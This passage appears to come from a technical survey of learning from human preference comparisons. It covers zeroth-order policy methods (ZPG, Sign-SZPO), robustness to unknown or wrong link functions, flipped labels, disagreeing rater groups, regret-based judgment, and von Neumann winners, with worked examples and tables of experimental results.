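| 1 | Positive slope, as in the logistic and probit links | T^(−1/2) |
| 3 | Flat at zero, such as 1/2 + x³ | T^(−1/6) |

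For every k above 0, no method can improve on these powers of T. Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm searches along one coordinate at a time and attains them without knowing k. Any method that observes noisy values instead of comparisons is also limited to T^(−1/2), so with a logistic or probit link, observing only the winner does not slow the rate of improvement.

Saha and colleagues extended the approach to functions that curve downwards less strictly. Their link is unknown, but it must make the better point more likely to win and rise fast enough near zero. Farther out, it need not be increasing. The algorithm compares θ + μu with θ − μu for a random unit vector u and takes a step of fixed length towards the winner. The average step over directions and answers points along the gradient, and its length is roughly proportional to the k-th power of the gradient's length.

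A flat link therefore slows the final approach to the peak. Getting within ε of the highest value takes about ε^(−2k) comparisons under the stricter curvature condition and ε^(−4k) without it. For k = 3, halving ε multiplies the number of comparisons by 64 with the condition and by 4,096 without it. For linear and logistic links, Saha and colleagues improve the rate without the condition from ε^(−4) to ε^(−3). The learner needs k and two constants to set its step sizes, but not the link's formula.

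In all this work, people compare the values themselves, with some noise. But a policy's value is an average over many possible trajectories, and people see only a few of them. Two methods by Zhang and Ying handle this in different ways.

### ZPG: inverting a known link

The earlier method, ZPG (zeroth-order policy gradient), estimates how much better the perturbed policy is. "Zeroth-order" means that it works from differences in value instead of derivatives. Each update has five steps:

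1. Draw a random direction v of length 1 and perturb the policy from θ to θ + μv.
2. Run both policies N times, which gives N pairs of trajectories.
3. Show each pair to M people and record the share p who prefer the perturbed policy's trajectory.
4. Convert each share into a difference in return, σ⁻¹(p), and average the N differences. This estimates V(θ + μv) − V(θ).
5. Multiply the estimate by (d/μ)v and change θ in proportion to the result.

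The factor d/μ makes the result an estimate of the gradient g, because the value changes by about μ(g·v) and the average of (g·v)v over random unit vectors v is g/d.

Step 4 requires a known link. It also requires a limit on extreme shares, because a unanimous panel would imply an infinite difference under the logistic link. Returns lie between 0 and H, which bounds the possible shares, so Zhang and Ying move any share outside those bounds to the nearest one. Since σ⁻¹ is curved, random errors in the shares do not average out completely. The factor d/μ magnifies the remaining bias, so μ cannot be very small.

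ZPG works in environments that involve chance, where the derivation of DPO fails. Zhang and Ying tested it on a grid of 25 squares in which every move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way. With simulated judges who followed the logistic link, ZPG averaged a return of 1.94. Fitting a reward model and then training on it averaged 1.80, a version of DPO that keeps collecting new comparisons averaged 1.71, and ordinary DPO averaged −4.13.

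In the next experiment, the judges followed an asymmetric link. ZPG, which was given the new link, reached 2.13. The reward-model method and online DPO still assumed the logistic link and reached 1.72 and 1.69, so the mismatch did little harm here. Each update used 1,000 pairs and 1,000 judges per pair, or a million answers. The theoretical bound on the total number of answers grows as d⁸.

### Sign-SZPO line by line

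Sign-SZPO, which Zhang and Ying published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026, keeps the perturbation but does not estimate the size of the improvement. One update works as follows:

1. Draw a vector v of d independent standard normal numbers and set θ′ = θ + μv.
2. Run each policy D times to produce a batch of D trajectories from θ and another from θ′. Do this N times, which gives N pairs of batches.
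3. For each pair, ask a person which batch is better on average.
4. Take a majority vote over the N answers. Set s = 1 if most favour θ′ and s = −1 if most favour θ.
5. Replace θ with θ + ηsv, where η is the step size.

A person prefers the batch from θ′ with probability σ(r̄1 − r̄0), where r̄1 is that batch's average return and r̄0 is the other batch's. The algorithm never evaluates the link function σ, which is unknown but must be smooth and increasing, have a positive slope at zero and satisfy σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

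Sign-SZPO moves the policy whether θ′ wins or loses. A loss for θ′ suggests that the opposite direction would improve the policy, so the policy moves that way. Dueling bandit gradient descent leaves the policy unchanged after a loss, as do simple evolution strategies, which try random changes and keep those that win.

To see why the steps lead uphill, suppose that the vote is correct and μ is small, so s is the sign of g·v. Split v into a part along the gradient, of signed length z, and a part at right angles to it. The sign s depends only on z. The sideways part is independent of z and equally likely to point either way, so it averages to zero. Multiplying z by its own sign gives |z|, and the average absolute value of a standard normal number is √(2/π), or about 0.80. Therefore

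E[sv] = 0.80 · g/‖g‖.

The average step points exactly along the gradient, but a single step is mostly perpendicular to it. For a policy with 6,000 parameters, a perturbation vector is about 77 units long, and on average only 0.80 units of that lie along the gradient. Steps must be small enough for the perpendicular movements to cancel before they make the policy worse, which is why the convergence bound grows with d.

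Wrong votes shorten the average uphill movement. If each vote were correct with probability 60%, independently of v, the movement would be a fifth as long as with no wrong votes, because the 40% of steps that were wrong would cancel an equal number of right ones, leaving a net 20%. In practice, wrong votes are most common when v is nearly at right angles to the gradient, where a step in either direction gains or loses little.

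### How large the perturbation should be

The size of the gradient measures how much room for local improvement remains. Zhang and Ying bound its average length after T updates, at a policy drawn at random from the run with probability proportional to its step size. Up to constants and logarithmic factors,

E‖g‖ ≤ √(Hd/T) + (δ_N + ε_D)/μ + μd.

Each quantity describes a different source of error:

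- **Too few updates, √(Hd/T).** Halving this term takes four times as many updates.
- **Too few votes, δ_N/μ.** The gap δ_N is the difference in value for which σ(δ_N) = 1/2 + √(2/N). Below it, a majority of N votes is unreliable. Under the logistic link, it is 0.41 for 200 votes and 0.04 for 20,000.
- **Unrepresentative trajectories, ε_D/μ.** Zhang and Ying call ε_D the distinguishability. If two policies differ by less than this in value, comparing batches of D trajectories may favour the worse policy even with unlimited votes.
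- **Curvature, μd.** A large perturbation may go past the region where the gradient describes the value well.

The perturbation changes the value by roughly μ‖g‖. When this change is smaller than δ_N + ε_D, the vote is unreliable, so progress can stop once the gradient's length is around (δ_N + ε_D)/μ. Curvature also changes the value, by an amount of order μ²d, because the squared length of v is about d. This can exceed the change from the slope once the gradient is shorter than about μd.

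Both problems occur even in a one-parameter policy. Let V(θ) = −θ², which is highest at θ = 0, and suppose that every trajectory's return equals the policy's value. The current policy has θ = −0.1.

- Adding 0.3 moves the policy in the right direction but past the peak, to 0.2. The value falls from −0.01 to −0.04, so most votes favour moving the wrong way.
- Adding 0.01 improves the value by only 0.0019. Under the logistic link, people prefer the better policy 50.05% of the time, and a majority vote needs about 3 million answers to be right with 95% probability.
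- Adding 0.1 reaches the peak and improves the value by 0.01, which reduces the number of answers to about 108,000.

In the bound, the best μ is of order √((δ_N + ε_D)/d). It gives

E‖g‖ ≤ √d · (√(H/T) + 1/(√σ′(0) · N^(1/4)) + √ε_D).

Halving the error from voting requires 16 times as many votes or a link four times as steep at zero. Unlike the bounds for fitting a reward, this bound contains only the link's slope at zero, because the method compares policies of nearly equal value. The returns of their individual trajectories can still differ widely, which affects ε_D.

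### When the majority prefers the worse policy

The three-outcome problem of Wang and colleagues shows why ε_D can be positive. Suppose the current policy always leads to s2, and the perturbed policy leads to s1 with probability 0.61 and to s3 with probability 0.39. People prefer s1 to s2 in 70% of comparisons and s3 to s2 in 20%. If they compare single trajectories, the perturbed policy wins

0.61 × 0.7 + 0.39 × 0.2 = 50.5%

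of the time. Under the logistic link, however, its value is 0.024 lower. More votes make this mistake more certain. With 100,000 single comparisons, the majority favours the worse policy with a probability of about 99.9%.

Comparing batches of trajectories corrects the error. With two trajectories per batch, the perturbed policy's batch contains one s1 and one s3 in 47.6% of cases. Its average return is then 0.27 below that of s2, and people prefer it 43.3% of the time. Including the batches with two identical outcomes, the perturbed policy wins 49.7% of comparisons, so the majority is now right. For very large batches, the figure approaches 49.4%, at which a majority vote needs about 19,000 answers to be right with 95% probability.

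The bent linear link fits the win rates of the three outcomes equally well, but under it the perturbed policy is better by 0.005 and wins 50.5% of comparisons at every batch size. Comparing batches therefore distinguishes the two links, which no number of single comparisons could do.

The additional information comes from the people, who now have to average returns in their heads. To compare a batch of one s1 and one s3 with a batch of two s2, a person must decide whether the gain from s1 outweighs the loss from s3. The answer depends on the sizes of the differences, which single comparisons reveal only through how often people make mistakes. If the batches are large, even a judge who never makes mistakes can provide this information.

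Comparing batches is also much harder for people. A person comparing two batches of 20 has to watch 40 trajectories and judge each batch by its average return, without giving too much weight to the best or worst trajectory. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not do this accurately for large batches and therefore prefer a small D. But their general bound on ε_D shrinks only as H/√D, so guaranteeing a small error requires a large D. For returns between 0 and 10 and a logistic link, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 1.2 even with 10,000 trajectories per batch. This is a worst case over all problems, and the lottery above needed batches of only two.

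Zhang and Ying give an example in which judges who compare trajectories more accurately can make the better policy harder to identify. One policy always earns a return of 1. The other earns 2 with probability q, and otherwise takes a gamble with a 20% chance of 5 and an 80% chance of 0. The gamble is also worth 1 on average, so the second policy is better by q. When single trajectories are compared, a judge who never errs prefers the second policy more than half the time only if q exceeds 0.375. Under the logistic link, the threshold is 0.277. Under a link that is linear over the whole range of returns, it is zero, because the average win rate then depends only on the difference in value.

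This complicates their recommendation to show each pair to several people and use the majority answer. A panel acts like a single judge with a steeper link, so a reliable vote needs fewer pairs. But as the panel grows, its link approaches that of a judge who never errs, and in this example the threshold rises from 0.277 towards 0.375.

When the link is known, ZPG handles the lottery without batches because it converts each pair's win rate into a difference in return before averaging. With the wrong link, an average over several pairs can have the wrong sign. For example, if people follow the bent link and ZPG uses the logistic one, it estimates that the perturbed policy is worse when it is actually better. Zhang and Ying suggest that a wrong link distorts only the length of ZPG's steps, not their direction, which is true if each update uses one pair of trajectories and enough judges.

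The two methods also differ in how much data they need. According to their bounds, halving the length of the remaining gradient requires 64 times as many answers and 1,024 times as many trajectories with Sign-SZPO, and 1,024 times as many answers and 64 times as many trajectories with ZPG. The number of answers therefore grows more slowly with Sign-SZPO, but each question covers more behaviour.

### Simulated robots

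Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two standard simulated robots, HalfCheetah (which runs on two legs) and Hopper (which hops on one). The policy was a small neural network with about 6,000 parameters, first trained to imitate 30 expert trajectories. Simulated judges followed either a logistic or a clipped linear link. ZPG, online DPO and the reward-model method always assumed the logistic link, which was wrong when the judges followed the clipped linear one. The table gives the final policy's average return over 50 random seeds, with confidence intervals.

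| Robot and judges | Reward model, then training | Online DPO | Evolution strategy | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, logistic | 8.7 ± 78.4 | 536.8 ± 45.4 | 168.8 ± 36.1 | 1733.5 ± 72.9 | 1588.9 ± 95.9 |
| HalfCheetah, linear | −37.0 ± 57.0 | 305.1 ± 51.3 | 224.2 ± 40.4 | 1345.6 ± 44.1 | 1541.7 ± 107.4 |
| Hopper, logistic | 194.7 ± 27.0 | 1249.8 ± 45.5 | 1857.7 ± 131.3 | 3078.8 ± 86.1 | 3054.7 ± 90.0 |
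| Hopper, linear | 195.0 ± 26.1 | 1213.3 ± 35.2 | 1443.2 ± 115.3 | 2830.8 ± 100.6 | 3006.1 ± 93.8 |

With logistic judges, ZPG had the highest average return on both robots, though its lead on Hopper was negligible. With linear judges, ZPG's return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on each. Sign-SZPO then had the highest average on both.

The mismatch may not account for all of ZPG's loss, because the linear judges were also noisier. On HalfCheetah, a logistic judge preferred a trajectory with a 100-point lead 57% of the time, and a linear judge 55%. The evolution strategy assumes no link, yet its return on Hopper fell by 414 when the judges changed. Sign-SZPO still worked with the same noisier answers, so the results support its robustness, but they do not isolate the effect of a wrong formula.

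The reward-model method did badly on both robots even when the assumed link was correct, so mismatch does not explain its failure either. Its policy ended up worse than the imitation policy it started from, although its score under the learned reward kept rising. The reward model had been trained on trajectories from that starting policy, so it may have been unreliable for the new behaviour that training produced.

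Each update in the experiments compared one pair of single trajectories (N = 1 and D = 1), but 101 simulated judges voted on every pair. For the 100-point lead on HalfCheetah, the majority of 101 logistic judges is right about 93% of the time, and the majority of 101 linear judges about 84%. ZPG and online DPO used the exact share of votes, while Sign-SZPO used only the majority.

The theorem does not cover these settings. Its term for voting errors is undefined for N of 8 or less, since 1/2 + √(2/N) is then at least 1. The method can still work with N = 1 because mistakes in single votes partly cancel over many small steps, as they do in the algorithm of Saha and colleagues. Zhang and Ying also passed the steps through AdamW, a standard optimiser that averages recent steps. On CartPole, a simpler task in which a cart balances a pole, they varied N from 1 to 64, and the policy improved faster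 per update with larger values.

The robots' movements are mostly deterministic, so a single trajectory reveals much about a policy's value, and Zhang and Ying consider ε_D small in these tasks. They also ran a grid world in which half of all moves were subject to random disturbance, with 1,000 trajectories between updates. Sign-SZPO nearly matched the best methods under logistic judges. Under linear judges, ZPG reached a similar final return but took longer. These tests also compared single trajectories, so the experiments don't show how well people, or even simulated judges, would compare batches.

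### Where the search stops

The theorem for Sign-SZPO concerns stationary points, where the gradient is zero. Such a point need not be the best policy. A policy with a low value can also have a small gradient. Suppose a policy chooses between an action with return 1 and an action with return 0, and takes the better one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). If this probability is 0.1%, the gradient is only about 0.001, although the policy is almost as bad as it can be. Small perturbations barely change its behaviour, so comparisons give the learner little information.

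Guaranteeing that a method reaches the best policy requires further assumptions. One sufficient assumption is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant multiple of the gap in value between the current policy and the best one. Zhang and Ying note that such conditions usually fail for neural networks. They conjecture that Sign-SZPO reaches the best policy when each situation and action has its own parameter, but they have no proof.

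Liu, Kline and Wei (2026), in *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that two methods converge to the best policy. Both methods build on ZPG's way of estimating differences in value and also keep the policy above a minimum level of safety. The proof covers finite sets of situations and actions, and policies that can represent any rule for choosing actions. Both methods invert known link functions, so the result does not extend to Sign-SZPO's setting, where the link is unknown.

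## Models known only in part: noise, differing raters and what people judge

Sign-SZPO does not use a formula for the link. Often, though, an analyst has a formula that is roughly right but wrong about one component: how careful people are, whether they all want the same thing, or which feature of a trajectory they judge.

### How careful the judge is

Suppose people answer according to σ(γx), where σ is the logistic link, x is the difference in reward between the two options, and the steepness γ is unknown. If all judges share the same γ, it only sets the unit of reward. Not knowing γ therefore matters mainly when something else fixes that unit, such as a KL penalty or a fixed list of candidate rewards, or when a learner combines answers from judges who differ in γ.

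In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) estimated γ in a separate calibration phase. They gave a person a known reward, asked for feedback based on it, and chose the γ that made the feedback most likely. If the person picks the trajectory with a reward higher by 1 in 70% of calibration comparisons, the estimate is γ = 0.847. In simulated grid worlds, a γ estimated from four known rewards with five queries each worked nearly as well as the true one. When the simulated people made many mistakes, the estimated γ worked much better than the usual default of γ = 1.

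Overestimating γ did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a person picks a trajectory that is worse by 2. With γ = 1, the true reward gives this mistake a probability of 11.9%. With γ = 5, the probability is 0.0045%, so the learner all but rules out the true reward after one slip. Underestimating γ mostly makes the learner less confident. (Ghosal and colleagues also state that if a person never errs, the true reward has the highest likelihood for every assumed γ. That is too strong, because a candidate with a larger gap in the same direction has a higher likelihood still.)

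A fitted γ can partly compensate for biases unrelated to random noise. It helped with simulated people who were short-sighted or who attended only to the most intense moments, but not with optimists and pessimists, who misjudge how likely good outcomes are. Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people, who answered comparisons and gave demonstrations using deliberately slippery controls. Fitting γ separately for each kind of feedback improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The method works only if people can pursue a reward assigned to them and pursue their own goals with the same care.

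If raters differ in γ but receive questions at random, the pooled win rate is an average of logistic curves. This average is not logistic, but it is the same increasing function of the reward gap for every pair, so Kallus's methods for a common unknown link can handle it. A γ that varies by question is harder to handle. Suppose people judge poems with γ = 0.5 and arithmetic with γ = 2. A reward gap of 1 then produces a win rate of 62.2% for poems and 88.1% for arithmetic. Fitting both with γ = 1 gives estimated gaps of 0.5 and 2, so training rewards an improvement in arithmetic four times as much as an equally large improvement in a poem.

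*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* describes two methods that relax the assumption of a single γ. MixDPO averages the preference probability over a learned distribution of sensitivities in the population, and Ada-DPO fits a separate scale for each comparison. According to the paper, such a scale does not necessarily measure annotators' noise, because people also disagree when a task is vague or they want different things.

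### Flipped answers

Some mistakes don't become rarer as the gap in reward grows: a person may misread a label or click the wrong button however obvious the answer is. The simplest model of such errors flips each answer with a probability ε below 1/2. If x is the difference in reward, the probability that the recorded answer favours τ1 is

(1 − ε)σ(x) + εσ(−x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(x).

Christiano and colleagues modify the link so that 10% of answers are random, which is the case ε = 5%. Let a be the chosen trajectory's lead over the other under a candidate reward. Each recorded answer then adds −ln(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(a)) to the loss.

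This formula limits the influence of any one answer. The plain logistic loss grows without bound as a becomes more negative, while the new loss never exceeds −ln ε, or 3.0 for ε = 5%. Since every recorded answer has a probability between ε and 1 − ε, no answer can shift the odds between two candidate rewards by more than a factor of (1 − ε)/ε, which is 19 at that ε. The table shows the slope of each loss, which measures how strongly one answer pushes the reward to agree with it.

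| Lead of the preferred trajectory, a | Logistic loss | Flip likelihood, ε = 5% | Robust DPO, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 1.05 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 1.06 |

Under the flip likelihood, an answer that strongly contradicts the current reward has almost no effect on training, because a flip is the more likely explanation. However, the loss is no longer convex. Training that starts from a bad reward may treat correct answers as flips and barely change the reward.

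The last column belongs to a different method. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the flip likelihood but replace it with a loss whose average over random flips equals DPO's loss on the clean answers. Writing ℓ(a) = ln(1 + exp(−a)) for the logistic loss, theirs is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(a) − εℓ(−a)]/(1 − 2ε) = ℓ(a) − εa/(1 − 2ε).

The extra term adds the same amount, ε/(1 − 2ε), to the pull of every answer, including flipped ones. The method is robust on average because unflipped answers outnumber flipped ones, but it does not limit the influence of any single answer. Raising a also lowers the loss without limit, so a model flexible enough to fit each answer separately could push the leads up indefinitely. The theory avoids this by bounding the policy's parameters.

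Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d features apart from a normalising constant, the error after n comparisons is of order √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), with further factors for the slope of the link and the KL penalty. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy therefore grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)². A flip rate ε of 10% multiplies this number by 1.6, and a rate of 40% multiplies it by 25. The proof assumes that the analyst knows ε, but in practice they suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

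Their main experiment trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews from 10,000 comparisons, 40% of which they had flipped. After 1,000 steps, the robust version's reviews averaged 0.99 when scored by a sentiment model, the same as for DPO trained on clean answers. DPO trained on the flipped answers scored 0.88, and conservative DPO, an earlier remedy that minimises (1 − ε)ℓ(a) + εℓ(−a), scored 0.83. This was a favourable test, because the flips were random and the experimenters had removed pairs with similar scores beforehand. On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with ε set to 10%, the robust version raised Llama-2-7b's win rate over its starting point by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO.

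*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) also finds that DPO handles flipped pairs poorly, and adds a parameter that changes how much each pair counts in training.

All these methods treat a minority answer as an error. If 20% of people sincerely prefer the other response, a model with a flip rate of 20% will treat their answers as noise.

### Two groups with different rewards

Suppose two equally large groups judge three responses. Each person follows the logistic link exactly, but the groups have different rewards.

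| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in group 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Reward in group 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Average reward | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 65.0% | 66.5% | 18.5% |

Group 1 prefers A to B 98.2% of the time and group 2 does so 11.9% of the time, so A beats B in 55.1% of the pooled answers. B beats C in 88.1% of them. Under a logistic link, A would then beat C in 90.1%, but it does so in only 74.9%. No other increasing link fits either, because A beats B but beats C less often than B does, which violates strong stochastic transitivity. Pooling the answers of two groups can therefore produce preferences that no single reward explains, even when everyone in both groups follows the Bradley–Terry model.

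A developer who fits one reward to these answers, with equally many comparisons of each pair, gets about 1.5 for both A and B. B comes out slightly higher, even though it has the lower average reward and loses to A in most direct comparisons.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) explain why in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They prove that when all pairs are equally common and every response has its own free parameter, the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count, the average win rate that Heckel and colleagues use as a score. The name comes from an equivalent voting rule. The rewards give this ranking because the best logistic fit reproduces each response's total number of wins, and the predicted total rises with the fitted reward. In the example, B has a higher count than A because both groups prefer B to C, while group 2 is indifferent between A and C. *Direct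 Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for DPO.

The fitted order does match the order of average rewards if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and that distribution meets a mild condition. The example violates this, because opinions vary widely about A but not at all about B. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more realistic violation. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. The high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the students who need it. Another theorem shows that no algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from such comparisons, even with unlimited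 data.

Raters can also benefit from lying when responses are ranked by Borda count. If group 1 in the example falsely claimed to prefer C to B every time, B's average win rate would fall to 44.5% and A would rank first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to learn a distribution of rewards for each response, either as a mean and a spread or as probabilities over fixed reward levels. They tried this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the data given to the model didn't record which. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of cases. For a model with fixed reward levels, the figure was 32% when they scored each response by its average reward and 13% when they used the lowest 1% of its distribution.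 With the second method, accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

A wide distribution shows that something is missing from the data but doesn't identify it. The method also treats the rewards of two compared responses as independent draws, although the same annotator judges both with the same goal.

### How much average reward a single fit can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average reward can be lost when people disagree. In their model, each person has a reward between 0 and 1 for every response and answers according to a logistic link with steepness γ. A method's distortion is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward the method achieves, in the worst case and with unlimited data, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

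Some distortion is unavoidable if each person answers only one query. Suppose γ = 10. A minority of 4.8% of people give A a reward of 1 and everything else 0, while the rest give A nothing and every other response 0.01. The minority almost always chooses A, and the majority leans against it only slightly, so every pair ends up at exactly 50%. The answers contain no clue to which response is A, yet its average reward is 0.048, five times that of any other. With many responses, a method can do little better than guess. For general γ the factor is

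(γ/2) · (1 + exp(−γ))/(1 − exp(−γ)),

or about γ/2 when γ is large. The loss comes from the flattening of the link, because a reward difference 100 times as large moves the win rate only 20 times as far from 50%.

| Method | Distortion without a limit on KL divergence | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one answer per person | At least about γ/2 | At least about γ/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about γ and order γ² | At least exponential in γ |
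| Nash learning | About γ/2 | About γ/2 |

Nash learning looks for a policy that no alternative beats, instead of using a single reward. It achieves the best possible figure in both settings.

The exponential entry comes from a mismatch between the responses that people compare and those that the policy can produce. In an example with γ = 10 again, nearly everyone gives response C a reward of 1, A 0.1 and B 0, but one person in 1,000 gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0. C beats both A and B almost every time, but B beats C slightly more often than A does, because B's few supporters choose it reliably. If C appears more than about 1,100 times as often as A or B in the comparisons, these rare wins over C determine the fit, and B gets a higher fitted reward than A. This error matters only if the reference policy hardly ever produces C. The limit on KL divergence then leaves only a choice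 between A and B, and RLHF picks B, even though the average reward of A is 100 times as high.

Developers often collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy itself, which rules out this mismatch. The distortion in that case has a lower bound of about γ, but Gölz and colleagues leave open how much larger it can be.

### What pairs hide and a third response reveals

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) notes that disagreement in pairwise answers may reflect lasting differences between people, ties that a forced choice hides, or both.

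Keertana Chidambaram, Karthik Vinay Seetharaman and Vasilis Syrgkanis studied the problem for DPO in 2025. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), they argue that pairwise answers can mix the preferences of different groups so that no analysis can separate them without further structure, and that comparisons of three responses can provide that structure.

Asking people to choose among three responses instead of two can distinguish populations that have the same pairwise win rates. In one population, half the people rank A above B above C, and the other half rank them in the opposite order. In another, everyone is indifferent and picks at random. Both populations produce a 50% win rate for every pair. But if people see all three responses and pick the best, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

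Several linked answers from the same person would work equally well here, because in the first population anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. Chidambaram and colleagues use richer answers of this kind to infer hidden types of people and train a policy for each type. The developer still has to decide which policy a new user gets, or how to weigh the types in a single policy.

### Total reward or regret

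Even a single careful judge may compare something other than total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are. Let V*(s) be the return that the best policy would achieve from situation s, and Q*(s, a) the return from taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The usual model and the proposed one are

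- **Total reward:** P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = σ(r(τ1) − r(τ0)), where r(τ) is the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- **Regret:** P(τ1 preferred to τ0) = σ(regret(τ0) − regret(τ1)), where regret(τ) is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps in the clip.

Regret is zero if every action in the clip is optimal and positive otherwise. When the outcomes of actions are deterministic, regret simplifies to V*(start) − [r(τ) + V*(end)], so it also depends on the state in which the clip ends.

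Suppose a robot starts five steps from a goal and loses one point per step until it reaches it. One clip shows the robot taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The first clip has no regret, but the second leaves the robot seven steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. A regret model with the logistic link therefore predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98.2% of the time. The two models can also favour opposite clips. In an example from the paper, one car speeds towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The second car drove better, even though it is the only one that has lost any reward so far.

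The models agree if both clips start in the same situation, run to the end of the episode and involve no randomness. A comparison of two complete answers to one prompt meets these conditions, so the difference between the models matters mainly for robots and longer interactions.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine the best policies even if the judge never errs and nobody knows the link. Comparisons based on total reward cannot do this in general, as the earlier lottery examples showed. A judge who goes by regret compares the decision to take the lottery with the decision to decline it, so the answer shows which decision is better. The judge must therefore already know what good behaviour looks like.

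To find out which model describes people better, researchers taught online workers a delivery game on a grid. Reaching the destination added 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and each move usually subtracted one or two. After removing people who misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average logistic loss on held-out answers was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave the actual answer a probability of about 57%, and the total-reward model about 54%. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation in people's answers unexplained.

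The difference mattered when data were scarce. With roughly 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned under the total-reward model. With 180 or more, rewards learned under either model always did. Knox and colleagues had even collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the total-reward model, which did worse than random behaviour without them.

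### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

A developer can also try to influence people so that their answers fit the chosen preference model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game. They displayed each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to work out one of these quantities, or only reworded the question. The table shows the share of answers that agreed with the intended model, first in a control group and then in the group they tried to influence.

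| Intervention | Total reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying the quantity had the largest effect overall, but it requires knowing the reward in advance. Training people to judge by total reward worked well and carried over to a new game. Regret had less room for improvement because people already tended to judge by it. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" raised agreement with total reward by about ten points, but asking which path reflected better decision-making had no effect on agreement with regret. When the game involved chance, a question intended to favour a third model moved people towards regret instead.

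Each group in the last three rows had only nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each. The significance tests treat these answers as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results.

Closer agreement with the model did not always produce a better reward, either. People trained to judge by total reward followed that model more closely than the control group did, but the rewards learned from their answers led to worse behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the limits of what can be learned from comparing total rewards.

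A more basic objection is that training may change what the answers measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people express their reward without changing the reward itself. But the people they trained to use total reward were asked to calculate which path had the highest score so far, instead of saying which path they preferred. Asked afterwards how often they agreed that the higher score marked the better path, they averaged 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The group trained on regret averaged 6.3. The researchers could check the learned reward against the true one because they had taught everyone the true reward. Without it, a developer in a real application could not tell whether trained annotators were expressing their own preferences more clearly or replacing them with the rule they had learned.

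## Learning from preferences without assuming a reward

Models of flipped answers, disagreeing groups and judgments of regret change how answers depend on reward, but they all assume that people have a reward. Without that assumption, we are left with a general preference function, which gives the probability that people prefer τ1 to τ0 for every pair of trajectories. These probabilities can take any values, as long as the probability of preferring τ1 to τ0 and the probability of preferring τ0 to τ1 add up to 1. A learner can estimate them from comparisons, but it has no return to maximise and needs another definition of the best policy.

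### A cycle and its von Neumann winner

Suppose people compare three responses to one prompt. They prefer A to B 70% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. Every response loses to another, so none is best. This cycle can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

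A randomized policy can still avoid losing. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which it produces A, B and C. Its lead over a 50% win rate is

- 0.1c − 0.2b against A,
- 0.2a − 0.3c against B,
- 0.3b − 0.1a against C.

None of these can be negative, so b ≤ c/2, c ≤ 2a/3 and a ≤ 3b. Together, these inequalities give a ≤ 3b ≤ 3c/2 ≤ a, so all three must be equalities. The von Neumann winner therefore produces A half the time, B a sixth of the time and C a third of the time, and it ties with every other policy.

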